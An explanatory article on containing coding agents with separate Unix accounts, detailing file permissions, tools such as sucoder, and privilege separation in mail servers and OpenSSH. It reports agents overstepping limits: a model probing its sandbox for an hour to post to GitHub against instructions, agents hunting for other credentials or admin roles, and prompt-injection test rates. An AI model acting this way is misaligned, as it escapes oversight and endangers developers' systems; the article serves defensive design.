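# Separate Unix user accounts as a way to contain coding agents

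## What a coding agent can do on a developer's machine

A coding agent is a program in which a language model reads and edits files and runs commands to do software work. Claude Code, from Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI, are two common ones. A developer usually starts the agent in a terminal on a laptop, under the same login used for mail, browsing and access to the company's servers. The agent can then do nearly anything on that machine that the developer can. One old way to limit this is to run the agent under a second user account, so that the operating system's ordinary file permissions keep it out of the developer's files. Unix has separated users this way since the 1970s, and Linux and macOS do the same.

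A program is a file on disk, and a process is a running copy of it with its own memory and ID number. Ordinary processes depend on the kernel, the core of the operating system, to access the disk, use the network and communicate with each other. To open a file, a process makes a request to the kernel, known as a system call, that specifies the file and whether the process wants to read or write. The kernel then either grants access or returns an error such as "Permission denied".

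The kernel identifies each user by a number, the UID, rather than by login name. Every process has a UID and one or more group numbers (GIDs). When a process tries to open a file, the kernel compares these numbers with the file's ownership and permissions. The check is the same whether a person or a language model wrote the command. Programs can have their own accounts, as web and mail servers commonly do. Root, the administrator account, has UID 0 and passes almost every permission check, so a process running as root can read nearly any file, change nearly any setting and stop other users' processes.

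### From the model's output to a running process

A language model produces text, so on its own it "can only propose shell commands", as OpenAI puts it. An ordinary program on the laptop, called the harness, runs the commands. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) traces one request through the Codex harness. The user asks for an architecture diagram in the file README.md. Codex sends the model that request and a list of tools, including a shell tool "for spawning new processes locally". The model replies with a structured message that names the shell tool, a command (`cat README.md`, which prints the file) and the folder to run it in. Codex runs the command, appends the output to the conversation and queries the model again. This loop can repeat hundreds of times for a single request, until the model produces a message for the user instead of another command.

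On Linux, the harness typically runs the command in two steps. It copies its own process with the system call fork, and the copy then calls execve, which replaces the program inside it with `cat`. According to *credentials(7)* in the Linux man-pages, the child process inherits its parent's user and group IDs, and the ID that determines who owns the process stays the same when the program changes. (Setuid programs, which run with the rights of the file's owner, are the exception.) So if the developer logged in as user 1000, the terminal, Codex and `cat` all run as user 1000. When `cat` requests README.md, the kernel grants access because the file also belongs to user 1000. It would grant access to the developer's private SSH key, which opens remote servers, for the same reason.

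Codex runs its shell tool in a sandbox, but Bolin notes that tools from MCP servers, add-on programs that give the model further abilities, run outside it. Claude Code has a similar split, according to guidance from the University of Vermont. Its built-in file tools run inside the agent's own process and shell commands run as child processes, but both can reach the same files. Restricting only one may therefore leave those files accessible through the other.

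User 1000, the developer's account, owns many credentials and the files that hold them. HelixML's *Your agent shouldn't be you* (2026), a vendor's account of the problem, lists git credentials, SSH keys, the login session of a cloud provider's command-line tool and the token for npm, the JavaScript package registry. The blog post *Your coding agent has your keys* adds Kubernetes configuration, the GitHub command-line login, the .env files inside projects and the shell's startup files, where developers store cloud keys and database addresses even though they know they shouldn't. The shell exports the secrets in its startup files as environment variables and passes them to each program it starts, through the mechanism described in Linux man-pages' *EXECVE(2)*. By convention, those programs pass the variables on to any programs they start.

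The agent can also reach the browser profile, with its cookies and history, every repository in the home directory, including those for other clients, and any service listening on the machine, such as a test database without a password. Because the agent runs under the developer's UID, its commands can send signals that stop the developer's other processes, such as an editor. Secrets that need a separate unlocking step, such as those in a password manager, are harder to reach.

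Ordinary file permissions don't protect a developer's files from a coding agent running under the developer's own account. On Linux, for example, Claude Code stores its API keys and tokens in a file with mode 0600, which lets only the owner read and write it. This protects the file from other accounts on the machine, but not from commands the agent runs, because they run as the owner.

### Mistakes, hijacking and persistence

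A boundary around an agent may contain accidents well but attacks badly, so it helps to consider these dangers separately. The simplest danger is that the agent makes a mistake. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, reported that Claude Code had deleted 48,000 of a developer's files in just over 100 seconds. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), a Ukrainian account of the same case, the developer had told the agent to copy some files, repair and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. Ten recovery jobs succeeded. The eleventh involved rebuilding a test area that contained 614 Windows folders that were pointers to the live files. While cleaning up, the agent followed the pointers and deleted about 55,550 files, of which 48,218 belonged to the working environment. It also deleted the file contents stored in the developer's Git repository, so Git could still list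 thousands of file names but could not restore what was in the files.

The agent unintentionally broke a clear instruction because it mistook the folders for something else. If its account had lacked permission to change the original folders, the deletions would have failed regardless of what the agent understood. Tom's Hardware describes a similar accident in *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*.

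Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* distinguishes honest mistakes, where the agent misjudges what an action will affect, from overeager behavior, where it understands the goal but goes further than the user would approve. The company's internal incident log includes cases where one agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to a computing cluster and another tried to change the structure of a production database.

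Other people can also turn the agent, or the code it runs, against the developer. In prompt injection, someone plants text in a file, a web page or a tool's output, and the model follows it as if it were the user's instruction. Attackers can also use malicious packages, because developers constantly install libraries that strangers wrote, and installation often runs code. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) mentions malware that arrives through hallucinated package names, where the model invents a library name that an attacker has already used for a published package, and the agent installs it.

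The success rate of injection varies greatly between models. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports tests that Anthropic commissioned from the firm Trajectory Labs, which tried 72 scenarios ten times each. The attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with full access, and 0.09% of the time on average against Anthropic's then latest models without additional safeguards. Anthropic has an interest in that comparison, and the tests left out both companies' own browser integrations and the protections built into them. Even a model that resisted every injection would not stop a malicious package that somebody had already installed, because the package's code runs as user 1000 without having to deceive the model.

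A third danger is an agent that runs into a restriction and keeps looking for a way past it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a new model, built for very long tasks, that often kept trying when a sandbox blocked it, whereas earlier models had stopped and returned to the user. In one evaluation, it spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox so that it could post results on GitHub, a public code-hosting site. Its user had told it to post them only to Slack, the company's chat system, but it followed the benchmark's instructions, which called for GitHub. OpenAI paused access, added monitoring of whole sessions and then restored limited use, and saw no serious circumvention over the next several weeks. A day after publishing this account, OpenAI also attributed a break-in at Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, to one of its own models,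 according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

Anthropic lists a misaligned model, one that pursues a goal of its own, among the reasons an agent might do damage, but says it does not currently see this in practice. The GitHub episode suggests that an agent can do damage without such a goal, since that agent was stubbornly trying to complete an ordinary task.

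Prasakis treats the agent as the adversary in every case, regardless of why it turned hostile. That is sensible when designing a sandbox for the worst case, but it hides the difference between accidents and deliberate attempts to escape, which matters a good deal when choosing between boundaries. A boundary with a few known holes may stop most accidents and still fail against an agent that spends an hour searching for gaps.

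### What to ask of a boundary

How well a boundary protects against each of these dangers depends on what the agent can read, what it can change, whom it can contact, and what more powerful identity it can gain. The first three match Anthropic's description of isolation as a limit on what a session can read, write and reach on the network.

The questions need separate answers because the same mechanism can be strict on one and lax on another. For example, Claude Code's sandbox for shell commands by default lets them write only to the project directory and its subdirectories, but lets them read the entire computer except for certain denied directories. The answers also depend on each other. An agent that can read a key can do far less damage with it if it can't contact anyone, and a block on network traffic gives little protection if the agent can edit the files that configure it.

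The question about identity starts with whether the agent can act as root. Many developers can run commands as root through a program called sudo, and if an agent can do so too, the answers to the other questions stop mattering. Identity also includes every account elsewhere for which the agent can reach a credential. One agent in Anthropic's incident log hit a login error partway through a task and began searching environment variables and configuration files for other tokens that might work. In another case inside the company, Claude was setting up read-only access to billing data and tried to use a cloud role with full administrative control. Anthropic says its automatic checks stopped the attempt.

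Without a boundary, a coding agent on an ordinary laptop can read and change whatever the developer can. It can also contact the whole internet and probably the office network, and it can take on any identity whose credentials are left on the machine.

### Why asking the developer is a weak substitute

For a long time, the usual safeguard was for the agent to ask the developer before acting. In Claude Code's manual mode, the agent starts with read-only permissions and requests approval before it edits a file, runs the tests or executes most commands. Wiesen writes in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that before Codex had a sandbox on Windows, users there had to either approve nearly every command, even reads, or give the agent full access without approval requests.

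Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* uses the term "approval fatigue" for what happens when people click "approve" all day and stop paying attention to what they are approving. Anthropic's remedy was to let shell commands run in a sandbox without asking, which cut the number of prompts by 84% in the company's internal use. Because the figure counts interruptions, it is mainly evidence about convenience. It bears on safety indirectly, since people are more likely to read the remaining prompts when there are fewer of them.

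In a later article on auto mode, Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. That number alone proves little, because most of the commands are presumably harmless. Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in the same article. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were working in a purpose-built environment where nothing of their own was at stake, which may have made them careless, and Anthropic was arguing for an alternative to manual approval. But the decline over a session is what one would expect from fatigue, and it is hard to explain by the artificial setting alone.

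A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with the permission prompts switched off. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written their own rule to let some shell commands run without a prompt. Often the rule allows any code written in a language such as Python, which in practice allows everything.

Even a developer who reads every request carefully approves only the text of a command, which may reveal very little about what the command will do. A request to run a project's tests looks the same whether the tests are harmless or a new dependency has added malicious code to them. Once approved, the command runs without further restriction, and Anthropic's security documentation warns that it "can still write anywhere your user account can". An operating system boundary, by contrast, applies to the system calls the process actually makes, including those made by any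 chain of programs it starts.

Claude Code's interactive terminal sessions now start by default in auto mode, in which a second model, instead of the developer, reviews actions and blocks those it judges unsafe. Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment, far more than the testers did. An earlier version missed 17% of a smaller set of 52 real overeager actions, and Anthropic advises against using auto mode in place of careful human review on high-stakes systems. Auto mode also only decides whether an action should run. Anthropic describes the second model as "a per-action control, not an isolation boundary", and still recommends isolation for unattended work.

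Four such boundaries are in common use or readily available, although fewer than 40% of the agent users in Prasakis's informal survey ran their agents in any sandbox. A separate account gives the agent's processes their own UID, so the kernel applies the developer's file permissions to them as it would to any other user. Bubblewrap is a small Linux tool that starts a program in new namespaces, which give it its own view of files, processes and the network, with only chosen files visible. A container packages a program with its own file system and runs it in namespaces on the host's kernel. A microVM is a pared-down virtual machine that starts quickly and has its own kernel, so the agent's system calls go to that kernel instead of the host's.

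## How a separate user account confines an agent

An administrator creates a second user on the machine for the agent, and the developer starts the agent as that user. The agent and all its commands then run under a different UID from the developer's, such as 1001 instead of 1000. Android similarly gives each phone app its own user, according to the PyPI page for *A⁴U²*, a tool for running agents this way.

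### How the kernel checks a file request

When a program requests a file by its path, such as `/home/dev/client/.env`, the kernel works through the path from left to right, as Linux man-pages' *path_resolution(7)* describes. At each directory, it checks whether the process has search permission, and if not, it stops and returns "Permission denied". A directory's execute flag grants search permission, which lets a process reach a file or subdirectory inside by name. The read flag only lets it list the names. A process that can search a directory but not read it can still open a file there if it already has the file's name.

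If part of the path is a symbolic link (a pointer to another path), the kernel follows it and makes the same checks along the new path. A link from the agent's folder into the developer's home therefore gives the agent no extra access.

Once the kernel reaches the file, it checks nine permission bits: read, write and execute for the owner, the same three for the file's group, and the same three for everyone else. Only one set applies to a given process. If the process's UID matches the owner, the kernel uses the owner's bits. If not, but one of the process's groups matches the file's group, it uses the group's bits. Otherwise, it uses the last three. The kernel stops at the first match, so a file's permissions can deny group members access that they give to everyone else.

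People usually write these permissions as three digits, one per set, adding 4 for read, 2 for write and 1 for execute. Mode 750 on a directory gives the owner full access (4+2+1), lets the group list and search it (4+1), and gives everyone else no access. Mode 644 on a file lets the owner read and write it and everyone else only read it. Mode 600 lets only the owner read and write it. Linux man-pages' *INODE(7)* also lists three special bits, which go in an optional digit at the front. Setuid is 4, setgid is 2, and the sticky bit, which restricts who can delete files from a shared directory, is 1.

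### New files, groups and access control lists

Most files keep the mode they got when a program created them. The program requests a mode, usually 666 for an ordinary file, and the kernel removes the bits listed in the process's umask. According to Linux man-pages' *umask(2)*, the typical umask is 022. It removes write permission for the group and for everyone else, leaving 644. So by default any account on the machine may read a new file, and often the only thing preventing this is a directory further up the path that other accounts can't enter. A umask of 007 would produce 660, which lets the group read and write the file and gives other accounts no access.

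Each process has a primary group and can have supplementary groups, up to 65,536 on current Linux. All of them count when the kernel checks access to a file. A login normally sets the list and child processes inherit it, so adding an account to a group has no effect on sessions that are already open. For the same reason, a launcher that switches an agent to UID 1001 but leaves the group list alone would let the agent keep all of the developer's groups.

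Groups are the usual way to share a project between two accounts. By default, a new file belongs to its creator's primary group, so the agent's files would soon be closed to the developer and vice versa. Setting the setgid bit on a directory makes new files take the directory's group and new subdirectories inherit the bit. According to GNU documentation, an ordinary `chmod 755` leaves the bit in place, so people rarely remove it by accident. But the bit only determines a file's group, not what the group can do with it. With a umask of 022, the other account could read the file but not edit it, so people also change the umask or add an access control list.

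An access control list gives separate permissions to users and groups beyond a file's owner and owning group. According to Linux man-pages' *acl(5)*, the system checks the owner first, then named users, then groups, then everyone else. The first category that matches decides, but if several groups match, only one of them has to grant the request. The list also has a mask, which limits the permissions named users and groups can get. In the manual's example, user lisa's entry allows reading and writing, but the mask allows only reading, so lisa can only read.

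On a file with an access control list, the group digit of the mode sets the mask, so a routine `chmod 640` can remove the agent's write access even though the entry granting it stays in the list. `ls -l` shows a plus sign next to files that have extra entries.

A directory can also have a default access control list that new files inherit, in which case the kernel ignores the umask. This is more dependable than expecting every program to run with the right umask. However, if a program deliberately creates a file with mode 600 in a shared folder, the other account can't open it, and a file moved into the folder with `mv` keeps its old permissions.

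The manual advises against using group entries to deny access, because helper programs can let a process drop its supplementary groups and escape the restriction. Leaving the agent without any matching permission is safer than putting it in a "forbidden" group.

### Five attempts by one agent

Suppose the developer's account is `dev`, with UID 1000 and a main group also named `dev`. The agent's account is `agent`, with UID 1001, a main group named `agent` and one supplementary group, `readers`. The developer's home directory, `/home/dev`, has mode 750 and belongs to user `dev` and group `dev`.

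The original repository is in `/srv/shop`. It belongs to user `dev` and group `readers`, with mode 2750 on its directories (the 2 is the setgid bit) and 640 on its files. The agent has its own clone in `/home/agent/shop`. Root owns `/home` and `/srv`, and both have mode 755, so any user can enter them.

| The agent tries to | What decides the outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Read `/home/dev/client/.env` (mode 644) | `/home/dev` gives other users no search permission | Denied |
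| Read `/srv/shop/app.py` (mode 640) | The agent is in `readers`, and the group digit, 4, includes reading | Allowed |
| Write to `/srv/shop/app.py` | The group digit, 4, doesn't include writing | Denied |
| Delete `/srv/shop/app.py` | Deleting a file changes its directory, where the group digit, 5, doesn't include writing | Denied |
| Write to `/home/agent/shop/app.py` (mode 644) | The agent owns the file, and the owner digit, 6, includes writing | Allowed |

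Anyone who could reach the `.env` file could read it, but the agent's request fails at the home directory, before the kernel checks the file's mode.

Permission to delete a file depends on its directory, because deleting the file removes its name from that directory. If `/srv/shop` had mode 2770, the agent could delete `app.py` and replace it with a different file, even though it had no permission to edit the original. For a repository to be read-only to the agent, both its files and its directories must be read-only.

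The setup gets harder if the original repository is inside `/home/dev`, where most developers keep their code. Adding the agent to the group `dev` would work, but it would also let the agent list the home directory and read every 644 file that isn't behind a closed subdirectory. An access control list can instead give the agent only search permission on `/home/dev`, which lets it pass through the directory but not list it. The agent could still open `client/.env` if it guessed the path, and `.env` is a common file name. Keeping shared repositories outside the home directory avoids the problem.

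### What else depends on the UID

The kernel also checks UIDs when one process sends a signal to another, so an agent under its own account can't stop the developer's editor or database. The developer likewise has to act as the agent or as root to kill a runaway process the agent leaves behind. Pressing Ctrl-C in the agent's terminal still works, because the kernel itself sends that signal to whatever is running in the foreground.

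A debugger can read and alter another program's memory, so the kernel lets an ordinary process debug only processes with matching user and group IDs. It applies a similar check before revealing a running program's environment variables. A malicious package running under the agent's account therefore can't read keys from the developer's running programs. If it ran as the developer, it often could, although some Linux distributions restrict debugging even within one account.

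The Linux man-pages list other uses of these IDs, including shared memory, scheduling priority and resource limits. For example, Linux counts each user's processes separately against the process limit, so an agent that keeps starting processes can exhaust its own allowance without using up the developer's.

The PyPI page also has a recipe for limiting the agent to 16 GB of memory and one and a half processor cores. It sets these limits on the agent account's "slice", the group that holds a user's processes under systemd, which manages services on most Linux systems. It's worth checking that the limits take effect, because systemd assigns processes to slices when a user logs in, and an agent that the developer launches from an existing terminal may stay in the developer's slice.

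Linux firewalls can also match outgoing traffic by the UID of the process that sent it, so a developer can filter the agent's connections without affecting the browser. The page's example redirects the agent's web traffic to a filtering proxy on the same machine, allows name lookups and drops everything else. It also needs a rule that accepts traffic to the proxy's port, because the kernel redirects the web traffic before applying the final "drop" rule. The example uses `iptables`, which handles only IPv4, so IPv6 needs equivalent rules.

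### sucoder: separate clones and review through git

Developers can do this setup by hand or use one of several published tools. SuCoder, a command-line tool, combines a separate account with plain git. The developer keeps the original repository, the agent works in a clone called a mirror, and the agent's changes come back as git branches.

In SuCoder's *Host Environment Setup Checklist*, root creates a user and a group, both named `coder` by default, and locks the account's password so that nobody can log in with one. The developer, who needs sudo rights, runs commands as `coder` through sudo. The tool's configuration directory in the developer's home gets the group `coder` and mode 750, and the configuration file gets mode 640, so the agent can read its settings but not change them. The agent can also read but not change its "skills", which are reusable instructions. If an agent could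 rewrite those, one bad session could affect all later ones.

Work on a project then goes as follows:

1. `sucoder prepare-canonical` sets the permissions on the original repository. It can also add the mirror to the original as a git remote named `coder`.
2. `sucoder agents-clone` creates the mirror, by default under `/var/tmp/coder-mirrors`, and `sucoder sync` refreshes it.
3. `sucoder start-task` creates a branch for the task, starting from a branch that the developer chooses.
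4. The agent edits files and commits to that branch. sucoder starts it with whatever flag gives that agent write access, such as `--yolo` for Codex.
5. The developer fetches the branch, reads the changes, and merges or discards them.

If the agent wrecks the mirror, the developer can delete it and clone again. The original changes only when the developer merges something, which also makes it obvious when to review the agent's work. Using a mirror requires some extra pushing and pulling. *Running Claude Code as yourself*, a developer's account of a similar setup on a Mac, rejects separate copies because work goes faster when both accounts can edit the same files.

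In sucoder's default setup, Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI all run as `coder`, so the kernel doesn't keep them out of each other's files, even though the project advertises one account per agent in its one-line description. If the original repository is in a home directory with mode 700 or 750, `coder` needs search permission on that directory as well as group read access to the repository. Granting that search permission has the side effects described above.

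### agent-as-unix-user: shared folders and printed commands

agent-as-unix-user, a Linux-only tool on PyPI, lets the developer and the agent work in the same folders. `au new` creates the agent's account, `au mount add --rw ~/example` makes one of the developer's folders available inside the agent's home with read and write access, and `au run` starts a program as the agent. Without `--rw`, the agent can only read the folder.

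`au new` creates a user, `agent`, and a group, `su-as-agent`, and adds the developer to the group. This is safe because it gives the developer access to the agent's files without giving the agent access to the developer's. The command also sets the agent's home directory to mode 2770, so that new files inherit the shared group, and adds a default access control list that lets the group edit them.

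The tool then compiles a small setuid program, which switches from the developer to the agent without asking for a password. Root owns it and its mode is 4750, so only members of the group can run it. When the developer types `au run`, the program does three things before it starts the requested command:

- It clears the environment variables, except for `LANG` and `TERM`, which hold the language and terminal type, and any that the developer passes explicitly with `--env`.
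- It drops all the groups inherited from the developer.
- It changes the UID and GID to the agent's.

Clearing the environment matters because the kernel's file checks don't stop an agent from reading a cloud key it inherited from the developer's shell. *Running Claude Code as yourself* instead uses `sudo -E`, which copies the developer's whole environment to the agent, and warns readers not to keep API tokens in that environment. This preserves the developer's paths and settings, but a single forgotten token could give the agent access that the separate account was meant to prevent.

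`au run` also compares the setuid program with a stored fingerprint before using it. The program is in the agent's home directory, so the agent could replace it. Without the check, a developer might run the replacement with the developer's own rights.

The tool prints each system command before running it. Creating an account takes 14 commands, eight of which use sudo, and the developer confirms before the first one runs. Anyone who knows basic Unix administration can follow the commands, or do the same thing without the tool. The list also shows that none of the commands changes the developer's home directory, so the project's claim that the agent "cannot read your home" is true only if that directory was already closed to other users.

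The project page lists three drawbacks. Creating the account requires root, although running commands as the agent afterwards doesn't. There is no network filter unless the developer adds one. Tools installed in the developer's home directory, where many install scripts put them, aren't easy to share, so the agent needs its own copies. The page describes the last drawback as partly a benefit, because an agent that could modify a shared tool could escape when the developer next ran it.

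### Why some developers choose this route

Most of the evidence about daily use comes from individual blog posts, which show what people find convenient but can't establish how often the account boundary has blocked an agent's actions.

Illuminated Computing's *My Claude Code Setup* (2026) gives the most detailed description, by a programmer who had run Claude Code under its own account on Debian for months. The programmer's own login had cloud and Kubernetes credentials, SSH keys, scripts for reaching client databases, and `.env` files from dozens of customers. Claude Code got similar configuration files without the secrets, an SSH key whose password only the programmer knows, and its own unprivileged Postgres users. The programmer pushes and pulls for it and handles anything that needs sudo. Both can work on the machine at once, and nobody has to maintain a virtual machine.

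Nearly all of these write-ups mention the freedom to turn off permission prompts. In ApostropheCMS's *How to be more productive with Claude Code, part 1*, the chief executive of a small software company says Claude Code needed too much attention with the prompts on. Its built-in sandbox didn't appeal either, because Claude Code could still read most of the computer and see the environment variables. The executive instead set up a $250 media server with two user accounts, `human` and `ai`, a shared group, a umask of 007 and a project folder with the setgid bit. Only `human` has the GitHub credentials, so a person has to review the code before it leaves the machine.

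Others do much less. One commenter on Hacker News creates a user with a single command and switches to it, so that the agent "can blow up its own files, but not mine". A commenter on Hacker Q&A creates a new user without sudo rights for each project. This also keeps the projects apart, but requires logging in to the agent separately for each one.

A post on DEV Community gives developers of software for running agents another reason to use separate accounts, arguing that if the operating system isolates the agent, their software needs no sandbox code and so can't ship sandbox bugs. This is a good argument about the software, but whoever configures the account can still make mistakes. The post also claims that the same commands work everywhere, which is true only for the basic permission bits. Linux and macOS have different commands for creating users and different access control lists. On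 a Mac, the agent's login details are also in a keychain that a script has to unlock each time. In *Running Claude Code as yourself*, the script fetches the password for the agent's keychain from the developer's keychain. It also has to update Claude Code as the developer before each session, because the agent doesn't have permission to replace the program.

McCanna recommended a separate account in *Keeping secrets from Claude Code*, with `.env` files at mode 600, but soon afterwards recommended bubblewrap instead in *A better way to limit Claude Code (and other coding agents!) access*. McCanna complained that a separate account required constantly adjusting file permissions, which is a burden when secrets are scattered among files that the agent needs, and that it didn't restrict the network. But McCanna's bubblewrap command for Claude Code includes the option `--share-net`, which also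 leaves the network open, so the open network is a reason to add a filter with either method.

### What a plain account leaves within reach

The agent can read its own files, whatever the developer shares with it, and any file that is readable by everyone and not inside a directory it can't enter. This last group includes most programs and much of the system's configuration, and reading these is mostly harmless. Whether the developer's home directory is open to other accounts matters most.

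Before version 21.04, Ubuntu's installer and the usual commands created home directories that every account could read, partly so that families sharing a computer could exchange files. Murray (2021), in *Private home directories for Ubuntu 21.04*, announced the change to mode 750 and gave a reason that also applies well to coding agents: even a computer with one human user has other accounts that run services, and an attacker who took over one of them could read that person's files. The new mode applies to new installations and newly created users. Home directories that date from before an upgrade can still be readable by every account, and `chmod 750` removes that access.

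Ubuntu kept 750 for home directories in a later version of its account-creation package, as Launchpad's *Merge ~skia/ubuntu/+source/adduser* shows. Debian uses 700 for ordinary users, according to its *NEWS* (2022), and Debian's *Seeking consensus for some changes in adduser* (2022) says that most other major distributions do too. A mode of 750 keeps an agent out just as 700 does, as long as the agent isn't in the home directory's group, which on these systems is usually a private group with the developer as its only member.

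The exceptions are mostly on company machines. Ubuntu may create a home directory at a user's first login, for example when the account comes from a central company directory. According to the Launchpad bug report *pam-mkhomedir does not honor private home directories*, a directory created this way can have mode 755, which lets other accounts list its contents. The quickest way to check is to run `ls -ld ~`, where the last three permission letters should all be dashes.

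Secrets can also leak through shared projects. A similar tool on GitHub comes with a warning that granting access to a project covers everything in it, including `.env` files and any tokens in git's configuration. Setting `.env` to mode 600 keeps the agent from reading it, but an agent that can write to the directory can still delete or replace the file. Giving the agent a copy of the project with its own test credentials is cleaner.

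The agent can change its own files, folders the developer has given it permission to write to, and public directories such as `/tmp`. It can't edit the developer's shell startup files, SSH settings or other projects. This is most of the protection a developer needs against accidents, because a mistaken delete command can't remove files that are off limits to the agent. But the command skips those files and still deletes everything the agent is allowed to remove. That can include the whole project if both accounts edit the same copy, so the developer should keep a recent copy of the repository somewhere the agent can't write.

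Without firewall rules, an agent running under a separate account can connect to anything the developer can. It can upload any file it can read, download and run programs, and try to reach other devices on the office or home network. It can also reach services on the same machine, because file permissions don't apply to ordinary network connections. A separate account therefore doesn't protect a local database that accepts such connections without a password. ApostropheCMS calls outgoing connections the "one important hole" in its setup, but accepts the risk because much of its code is open source and the rest has little value to a thief.

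The agent can't switch to the developer's account or to root unless something on the machine lets it, and the most common such thing is sudo. In *Sandbox Coding Agents with a Separate User Account*, a developer reports seeing the agent check many times whether it could use sudo without a password. The agent may only be trying to install a missing package, but its account must not have passwordless sudo. Membership in the `docker` group is almost as powerful, because anyone who can control a standard Docker installation can use it to act as root. The programmer at Illuminated Computing refused to add Claude Code to that group and said that running containers was the biggest annoyance of the setup. Rootless Docker, which runs under an ordinary account, may solve this problem, but the programmer hadn't tried it.

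Passwords typed into the agent's session are also exposed. The programmer at Illuminated Computing unlocks the agent's SSH key from a terminal that runs under the agent's account, and worries that a future model might install a keylogger there. Fetching the agent's commits and pushing them from the developer's own account would avoid this risk.

The programmer also worries that a flaw in Linux could let an ordinary user become root, and now installs updates by hand more often instead of waiting for the automatic ones. The agent's processes use the same kernel as the developer's programs, so one serious kernel flaw could defeat all the permissions described here.

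## Privilege separation in daemons and what it shows

Administrators gave programs their own user accounts long before coding agents existed. They did this mostly for daemons, which run in the background to provide a service such as mail or remote login. Some daemons also run their parts under separate accounts, so that an attacker who takes over one part doesn't gain the rights of the rest. This technique, called privilege separation, has been in use for about thirty years, long enough to show how well Unix accounts contain compromised code.

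Privilege separation is easy to confuse with least privilege and dropping root. Least privilege is the general principle, usually credited to Saltzer and Schroeder, that every program and user should have only the rights needed for the job. Dropping root is a simple way to apply it. A daemon starts as root, does something only root can do, such as opening a low-numbered network port, and then switches permanently to an ordinary account. That isn't enough for a daemon that keeps needing root, such as a remote login server, which has to start sessions for whichever users log in. With privilege separation, one small process keeps root, while another process without it does most of the work and sends the first a request when it needs something only root can do.

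*SoK* (Lefeuvre, Dautenhahn and colleagues, 2024), a review of 211 research works and 61 mainstream systems, defines this kind of splitting as least privilege applied within a single program and treats separation between users as a neighboring subject. By that definition, running a whole agent under a second account isn't privilege separation, because the agent itself isn't split. The comparison is still useful because the kernel enforces both boundaries with UIDs, but a separated daemon also has a carefully written privileged half, which most agent setups lack.

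### Mail servers: from one root process to many accounts

In the mid-1990s, Sendmail was the most popular mail server on the Internet. It needed root to act on behalf of each recipient, for example to run the commands that users had put in their mail-forwarding files, but it also ran as root for everything else. Venema (2010) points out in *Postfix, past present and future* that when a program like this has no internal barriers, a single mistake can let someone on the network run any command as root.

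Daniel J. Bernstein wrote qmail, a competing mail server, out of frustration with Sendmail's security holes. Bernstein's *The qmail security guarantee* counts fourteen of these holes in 1996 and 1997. Of the twenty most recent at the time of writing, eleven were exploitable only because the entire Sendmail system was setuid. Arranging privileges differently would therefore have stopped those eleven, even with the faulty code still in place.

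Bernstein's *Some thoughts on security after ten years of qmail 1.0* (2007) gives a later example. In 2003, the researcher Mark Dowd found a flaw in the Sendmail code that extracts an email address from a message header. Extracting an address needs no special privileges, but until administrators installed the fix, an attacker could gain root on a server by sending it an email.

qmail divides the same work among separate programs and accounts:

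| Program | Job | Account |
|---|---|---|
| qmail-smtpd | Receives mail from the network | `qmaild` |
| qmail-queue | Adds messages to the queue | `qmailq` |
| qmail-send | Manages the queue | `qmails` |
| qmail-rspawn and qmail-remote | Send mail to other servers | `qmailr` |
| qmail-lspawn | Starts local deliveries | root |
| qmail-local | Delivers a message to a user | The recipient's |

In qmail, only qmail-lspawn and qmail-start, which starts the mail system, run as root. The *conf-users* file lists further accounts for jobs such as keeping logs. An attacker who takes over qmail-smtpd, the program most exposed to strangers, gets the account `qmaild`, which can't alter the queue manager or open users' mailboxes.

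qmail also relies on the kernel for checks that Sendmail did itself. Sendmail had its own code to work out whether a user was allowed to read a forwarding file and to remember which user was responsible for each command in it. This code had quite a few bugs. Bernstein once looked through thousands of files created by a forwarding command and found that Sendmail had occasionally run the command under someone else's UID. qmail simply starts qmail-local under the recipient's UID, and the kernel takes care of the rest. The price is one extra process per delivery. The DEV Community post argued for separate agent accounts on the same grounds.

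Venema's mail server, Postfix, which IBM released in 1998, uses fewer accounts. Most of its daemons share one account with few rights. Many of them also run in a chroot, a directory that the kernel presents to a process as the top of the file system, so the process can't name any file outside it. According to comments in Postfix's configuration file, only three kinds of delivery daemon need root.

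An early security overview from the Postfix project explains that there is no direct path from the network to the programs that deliver mail locally, so an intruder has to break through several programs in turn. A master daemon starts most of the programs, so they don't inherit open files or environment variables from a user's process. For the same reason, agent-as-unix-user clears the environment before it starts an agent. The overview describes a chroot combined with low privilege as "no guarantee against system compromise" but a considerable hurdle.

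Splitting Postfix into separate programs also made it easier to maintain. By 2010 it had 24 daemons and 13 commands, and Venema found it easier to add features by changing a small program or writing a new one. This benefit came only after someone had built the mechanisms for the programs to communicate.

### How OpenSSH splits a login

A mail server is fairly easy to divide because mail passes through it in stages. Remote login is harder, because the same connection starts with a stranger and ends with a user who has full access to an account. OpenSSH's server, sshd, needs root throughout to prove the server's identity with a private key, check passwords and open terminals for users. In older versions, the process that handled each connection kept root until the user disconnected, so an error almost anywhere in it could give an attacker control of the whole machine.

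Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003), in *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, describe how they split it. They call the process that keeps root the monitor. A password login goes like this:

1. The main sshd process, running as root, accepts a connection and forks a process to serve it. This process becomes the monitor and forks a child.
2. The child moves into a chroot with no files in it and switches to an account with no rights of its own. From then on, the child handles everything that arrives from the network.
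3. The child asks the monitor for the parameters it needs to agree on an encryption key with the user's computer, and then for a signature that proves the server's identity. It can make each of these requests only once.
4. The child passes on the user name, and the monitor replies whether that user may log in.
5. The child passes on the password, and the monitor replies whether it is correct.
6. If it is, the child hands over the state of the connection and exits. The monitor then forks a new child, which switches to the user's UID.

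At each stage, the monitor accepts only a short list of requests. If a child requests a password check before supplying a user name, for example, the monitor shuts down. The monitor can be this strict because the exact sequence of a login is known in advance.

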